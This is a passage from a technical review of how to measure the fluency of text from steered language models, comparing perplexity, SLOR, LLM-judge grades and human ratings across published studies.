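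Other researchers have found the same tendency in absolute grades. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes earlier work that called it familiarity bias. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) measured it as the rank correlation between a text's log-likelihood and the judge's grade minus the human grade, where zero means no bias. On sentences generated from structured data, GPT-3.5 had a bias of 0.26 for fluency and 0.43 for relevance, and a Llama 2 model had 0.20 and 0.28. The bias was smaller for fluency, the criterion that matters most here, but still present. The researchers used the total log-likelihood rather than an average per token, so part of the correlation could come from length.

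OpenAI did not provide the necessary likelihoods for GPT-3.5, so Llama 2's were used instead. GPT-3.5's grades were biased toward text to which Llama 2, another company's model, assigned high likelihood. A judge whose developer did not make the reference model, such as the one Herbster and colleagues used, may therefore share some errors with the likelihood score.

More recent studies suggest that probability explains only part of judges' preferences:

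- Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave responses from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. Accounting for how probable each response was under the judge reduced the estimated effect of shared family by 61%, but a smaller effect remained. They warn that this doesn't prove that probability causes the preference.

- Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges choose between answers in English and other languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9 to 16% of the variation. A preference for English remained when perplexity differences were equal.

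- Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, included GPT-oss-120B among their judges. Across the open-weight judges, favoritism toward their own output did not rise or fall consistently with perplexity, although the estimates were very uncertain. The favoritism was stronger in pairwise comparisons than in direct grading.

Some reported favoritism may not be bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. That finding concerns a judge's preference for its own text, so it does not rule out a preference for probable text in general.

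None of these studies shows how strongly GPT-oss-120B's grades favor probable text written by other models. The Qwen results suggest that its coherence grades do not just track probability, since it gave high grades to text that was improbable under the reference model. On Llama, where the measures agree, a shared bias toward probable text could explain some of the agreement. Because the judge's weights are public, researchers could test this directly by computing each response's probability under the judge and checking whether it predicts the coherence grade better than it predicts human ratings.

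### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference cross-entropy | Frequent improbable wording, and drift from what the reference model would write | Loops, bland text and anything outside the scored window; it also marks down fluent text that doesn't fit the reference prompt |
| Embedding similarity to aligned responses | Missing or different content | Repetition and small errors; it also marks down good answers that differ from the aligned one |
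| Judge's coherence grade | Most text that has clearly broken down, including late in a response | Small differences between acceptable responses, and damage on other kinds of prompt; it may favor probable text |
| Pairwise comparison by a judge | Which of two settings the judge prefers, even when their grades are close | Poor quality shared by all the responses, unless unsteered ones are included; order and length can also affect the verdict |

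## Agreement with human ratings

LLM judges, embeddings and likelihood scores are all substitutes for human ratings. Steering researchers who collected human ratings did so mainly to check an LLM judge, so the evidence linking likelihood to human opinion of steered text is indirect. Studies of other kinds of text have tested directly how well likelihood predicts human ratings, with conflicting results.

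### Perplexity and fluency in steered text

Macocco and colleagues tested how well measures of text quality that take little compute agree with an LLM judge's fluency grades. They used 100 short prompts with no particular subject, such as "Describe a place", and tried to get models to include one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf. For each concept, every combination of model and method produced 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. The 48 combinations paired each of eight model versions with five methods and with no intervention. They averaged each measure within each combination and computed rank correlations across the 48 averages.

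Perplexity had a correlation of 0 with fluency (95% confidence interval about −0.28 to 0.28), while the type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81 (about 0.68 to 0.89). These intervals treat the 48 data points as independent, but the real uncertainty may be larger because the same eight models appear six times each.

The type-token ratio did well partly because steering in this study tended to fail by making models repeat the target concept, and the judge's instructions give repetitive text as an example of what deserves a 0. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler damage.

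The zero correlation between perplexity and fluency could be the result of two opposite tendencies canceling out. Garbled text tends to have high perplexity and low fluency. But steering often made base models repeat themselves, which lowers both perplexity and fluency. Instruction-tuned models mostly resisted steering, so their fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2, but their responses were shorter and used a richer vocabulary, which raises perplexity. In both cases, higher perplexity goes with higher fluency. Separate correlations for base and instruction-tuned models would help to show whether the tendencies canceled out.

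To check the judge, the researchers graded about 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which model or method had produced them. They measured agreement with linear kappa, which counts a two-point difference as twice as bad as a one-point difference:

κ = 1 − (average difference / average difference expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between the judge and the human rater, it was 0.62 for fluency, 0.78 for the presence of the concept, and 0.46 for following the instruction. Their fluency grades differed by 0.17 points on average, and a kappa of 0.62 implies that randomly shuffled grades would have differed by about 0.44. On 30 continuations that all the researchers graded, their average kappa with one another was 0.82, so they agreed with each other more than the judge agreed with them.

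The human raters used the same instructions as the judge, including the one about repetition. Their agreement with the judge therefore shows that it applies those instructions much as the researchers would. Ordinary readers without instructions might weigh repetition, odd wording and grammar differently.

Bhalla and colleagues had people rate 100 outputs from each of four models without knowing where they came from. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's coherence grades was 0.94 for Llama 3 8B, 0.80 for both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2, and 0.71 for GPT-2 small. The researchers also counted errors with LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker. Error counts correlated negatively with the coherence grades, with values between −0.78 and −0.96. They tracked the grades about as closely as the human ratings did, even though LanguageTool doesn't check whether a response fits its prompt.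 Perplexity did not track the coherence grades.

### From the judge to human readers

Neither study compared perplexity with human ratings directly. Both compared perplexity with a judge, and the judge with people. Even if both of those correlations are known exactly, the correlation between perplexity and human ratings can take a wide range of values. For ordinary (Pearson) correlations measured on the same responses, the limits are

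r(P, H) = r(P, J) × r(J, H) ± √[(1 − r(P, J)²) × (1 − r(J, H)²)]

where P is perplexity, J the judge's grade and H the human rating. Suppose perplexity has no correlation with the judge's grades, and the judge's grades have a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings. Perplexity could then have a correlation with human ratings anywhere from −0.60 to 0.60. With a judge as good as the one for Llama 3 8B (0.94), the range narrows to between −0.34 and 0.34.

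This problem is probably smaller for the averages that Macocco and colleagues used, because each covers thousands of continuations and the judge's random errors mostly cancel out. Only a consistent error, such as overrating one method's style, would make these averages differ much from human ones.

But a correlation between averages is weak evidence about single responses. Tan and colleagues found a correlation of one sign for averages and the opposite sign for single responses, so perplexity might help pick out the worst responses from one steered model even if it can't rank steering methods.

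Both studies also computed perplexity with an outside model, so their results don't show how well the original model's likelihood would do.

None of the steering studies covered here compares the unsteered model's likelihood with human ratings of the same steered text. Herbster et al. and Pan et al. scored text with the unsteered model, but compared the scores with an LLM judge's grades. Luikham graded 120 responses by hand, but measured the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

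The missing comparison between likelihood and human ratings would require relatively few ratings. If the true correlation were 0.3, about 85 rated responses would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would need roughly that many for each steering setting, because pooling responses from all strengths would mix differences within a setting with differences between settings.

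### Acceptability ratings and rare words

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, tested whether language models could predict how acceptable people find a sentence. To get sentences of varying quality, they used software to translate ordinary sentences into another language and back, which introduces errors. Crowd workers then rated the results.

Raw probability can't serve as a measure of acceptability. In one example, a well-formed sentence about hunting had an average rating of 3.69 out of 4, but it appears only once in a collection of nearly five million sentences and would probably not appear at all in another collection of that size. A fixed cutoff doesn't work either. If every sentence with a probability above 0.01 counted as acceptable, a language could have at most 100 acceptable sentences, since probabilities add up to one.

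Dividing the log-probability by sentence length, as the reference cross-entropy does, removes that limit. It leaves the effect of word frequency, however. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but "yak" is much rarer. A measure called the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) corrects for both length and frequency:

SLOR(S) = [ln p(S) − ln u(S)] / |S|

Here p(S) is the model's probability for the sentence, |S| is its length in tokens, and u(S) is the product of the tokens' probabilities based only on how common each token is. The score is the average amount by which context makes each token more probable. The values in the table below are invented and are in nats per token.

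| Sentence | Cross-entropy | Average without context | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw a cat" | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| "I saw a yak" | 4.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| "I saw a the" | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

Cross-entropy ranks the ungrammatical sentence above the one about the yak. SLOR gives the two good sentences the same score and the ungrammatical one a much lower score.

*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) applied this measure to machine-written text. The text came from four systems that shortened sentences and short paragraphs from news, letters, journals and non-fiction. Three to five people rated the fluency of each of the 2,955 results from 1 to 3. Kann and colleagues scored the same results with two small language models trained on news, one that reads whole words and one that splits rare words into pieces, as current models do. The table below shows how strongly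 each score correlated with the human ratings for each model.

| Score | Whole words | Word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| SLOR | 0.454 | 0.437 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| Perplexity | 0.325 | 0.344 |

These correlations are modest, but so was the agreement among the raters (a weighted kappa of 0.34), which limits how closely any score can match their ratings. A standard measure of overlap with human-written versions reached a correlation of 0.429, so likelihood did about as well without needing human-written text for comparison.

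Perplexity correlated less well with human ratings than cross-entropy did, although both contain the same information. The correlation used here measures how closely the data follow a straight line, and perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, which stretches out the highest values. Researchers who correlate scores for steered text with human ratings should therefore use cross-entropy, or a rank correlation, which is the same for both measures.

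With word pieces, SLOR's advantage over cross-entropy was only 0.024. The advantage also isn't reliable across models, since *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did not perform well with the models tested there.

SLOR also has a serious flaw for steered text, because it rewards loops even more than cross-entropy does. Repetition makes a word easier to predict from context but doesn't change how common the word is in general. The earlier example was an odd ten-token phrase averaging 4 nats per token, followed by four copies at 0.1 nats per token. If its words average 8 nats without context, SLOR is 4.0 for the phrase alone and 7.1 for the whole loop. An ordinary response with a cross-entropy of 0.75 and an average of 6.5 without context would score 5.75, which is lower than the loop. The correction could help with rare, sensible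 words, but only after a separate check has removed repetitive responses.

### The likelihood trap

The sentences in these experiments were mostly ordinary text with errors, so they provide little evidence about text that is too probable. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, covered the whole range of probabilities. They had GPT-2 Large continue 20-word openings for 30 tokens, then chose 100 continuations that varied widely in probability. A pool of 146 crowd workers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

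Human ratings rose with log-probability up to a total of about −58 over 30 tokens (1.9 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 7), then fell. The researchers call this the likelihood trap. For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation has a log-probability of −74 (2.5 nats per token), while one that soon starts repeating the opening has −14 (0.5 nats). For another opening, about a company's phone menu, a string of gibberish has −229 (7.6 nats).

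This adds evidence on improbable texts, which were rare in the study by Meister and colleagues. Here people gave poor ratings to both the least and the most probable continuations.

The turning point is below the perplexity of 12.4 that Holtzman and colleagues measured for human-written web text under the same model, so ratings seem to have kept improving even as text became more predictable than human writing. Steered text that scores slightly below the baseline is therefore not necessarily worse. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and lengths. The exact turning point is also uncertain, since the curve has 20 points, each averaged over five texts.

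Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary samples were more probable than the turning point. The trap therefore rarely affects an unsteered model that samples from its full probability distribution, but steering can push a model's text past that point.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use their finding to generate better text. Their method discarded any sample above the turning point and favored the most probable of the rest. It did worse than all the standard sampling methods they tested, and they suggest two reasons that also matter for scoring steered text:

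- A single cutoff doesn't suit every prompt. It removed almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others. A steering study avoids this by comparing each response with unsteered responses to the same prompt.

- Texts with the same probability can differ in quality. When the researchers paired texts of equal total probability, raters clearly preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those sampled from the full probabilities. No cutoff or band on the total could separate such texts.

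The raters often disagreed about individual texts. Their agreement in pairwise comparisons was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rise and fall is therefore a pattern in average ratings, and a score would predict one person's rating much less well than the average rating.

### Rankings of whole models

Perplexity can agree well with people on how to rank models. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two texts was more human-like, sensible or interesting. They used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the answers to each question into a ranking, then computed its rank correlation with several automatic measures.

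| Question | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| More human-like | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| More sensible | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| More interesting | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

Self-BLEU measures how much a model's texts overlap with one another. MAUVE, the measure the paper introduces, converts human and machine texts into embeddings, sorts the embeddings into groups, and compares how the two kinds of text are distributed across the groups.

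The correlation of 0.81 for perplexity and the zero that Macocco and colleagues found may be compatible, even though both compare averages rather than single texts, because a ranking can use perplexity in two ways. It can put the lowest value first, or the value closest to that of human text. The second kind of ranking penalizes loops, so a high correlation from it would support matching a baseline but not choosing the lowest score.

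MAUVE did best on all three questions, but it requires human text of the right kind. Macocco and colleagues decided against it because collecting human writing on every concept, in all the styles a model might use, would be expensive. Unsteered responses could serve as the comparison text instead, but the score would then reflect the intended change as well as damage, as the reference cross-entropy does.

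### When people prefer the more probable response

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that people tend to prefer probable text, although the likelihood trap might suggest that they find it dull. The researchers suspected that models trained on human preferences give such similar answers because raters favor familiar text. They call this typicality bias and connect it to findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read.

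They tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people had rated for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each response's average log-probability per token under a large base model. They then estimated how strongly the difference in log-probability predicted which response got the higher helpfulness rating:

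log-odds that A beats B = α × (average log-probability of A − average log-probability of B)

The estimated α was 0.57 with a Llama model as the scorer and 0.65 with a GLM model. With an α of 0.57, a response whose cross-entropy is 0.5 nats lower than the other's has odds of 1.33 to 1, or a 57% chance, of being rated more helpful. The effect is clearly real, but most of the outcome depends on other factors. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was slightly smaller (0.46 and 0.49).

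A second test used five base models and four collections of preferences, with 2,500 pairs from each. The base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figure differs from 50% by less than the margin of error. This test is also weaker evidence about people, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one collection and another mixes human and automatic preferences.

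*Verbalized Sampling* treats this preference as a bias because it remains among equally correct responses. But correct responses can differ in clarity, grammar and organization. If clear writing is both more probable and more helpful, part of α reflects real quality, and a likelihood score would partly measure that quality. Length may also contribute to α, since longer responses tend to have a lower average cross-entropy and raters may find them more helpful because they contain more information.

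### Why the results differ

One reason is that a correlation only detects a steady rise or fall. Suppose five steering settings have cross-entropies of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 nats and fluency grades of 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0. Fluency depends entirely on cross-entropy here, but their correlation is zero. The rank correlation between fluency and distance from a baseline of 2.5 nats is −1. Macocco and colleagues correlated fluency with perplexity itself, so their result is stronger evidence against preferring the lowest score than against comparing scores with a baseline. Distance from a baseline could still misjudge some text, because their fine-tuned models wrote fluent text with high perplexity and Pletenev found loops only 15% above the baseline.

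The responses in HelpSteer, which people rated for helpfulness, probably cover a much smaller part of this curve, since few are likely to be repetitive loops. If nearly all of them are less probable than the turning point, the likelihood trap would predict that raters prefer more probable text.

The size of a correlation also depends on how much quality varies. Suppose cross-entropy reflects quality plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1. If quality also has a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with cross-entropy is 0.71. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.29, even though cross-entropy depends on quality in the same way as before. Kann and colleagues saw this in their data. Cross-entropy had a correlation of 0.40 with fluency across all four systems, but only 0.13 to 0.34 within single systems, whose outputs were more alike.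 The correlation is likely to drop similarly in a steering study that keeps only mild strengths.

Agreement also depends on how the text is damaged. Errors from machine translation or sentence shortening usually leave a word wrong or missing, so the text departs from what the model predicts and cross-entropy rises. Steering can cause such errors too, but it can also cause loops, which lower cross-entropy. The more of a study's texts contain loops, the weaker the overall agreement between likelihood and ratings will be.

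Lau and colleagues, Kann and colleagues, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, and *Verbalized Sampling* all scored text with models trained only to predict text. The usual reference model in a steering study is the unsteered model, which is often instruction-tuned, so its scores might agree less well with human ratings when a response is fluent but doesn't sound like an assistant.

Finally, the raters answered different questions. In the *MAUVE* comparison, the agreement between perplexity and human ratings fell from 0.81 to 0.64 when the question changed from which text was more human-like to which was more interesting. Helpfulness, acceptability and fluency are also distinct qualities, and a vivid or unexpected sentence could score well on one and badly on another.

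Raters' judgments also depend on how much context they see. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated sentences either alone or as part of a document. The ratings were closer together when people saw the document. In a steering study, raters may mark down a fluent response for being off topic, but only if they see the prompt. The reference model's score similarly depends on the prompt, so a fair comparison would give raters the same context as the model.
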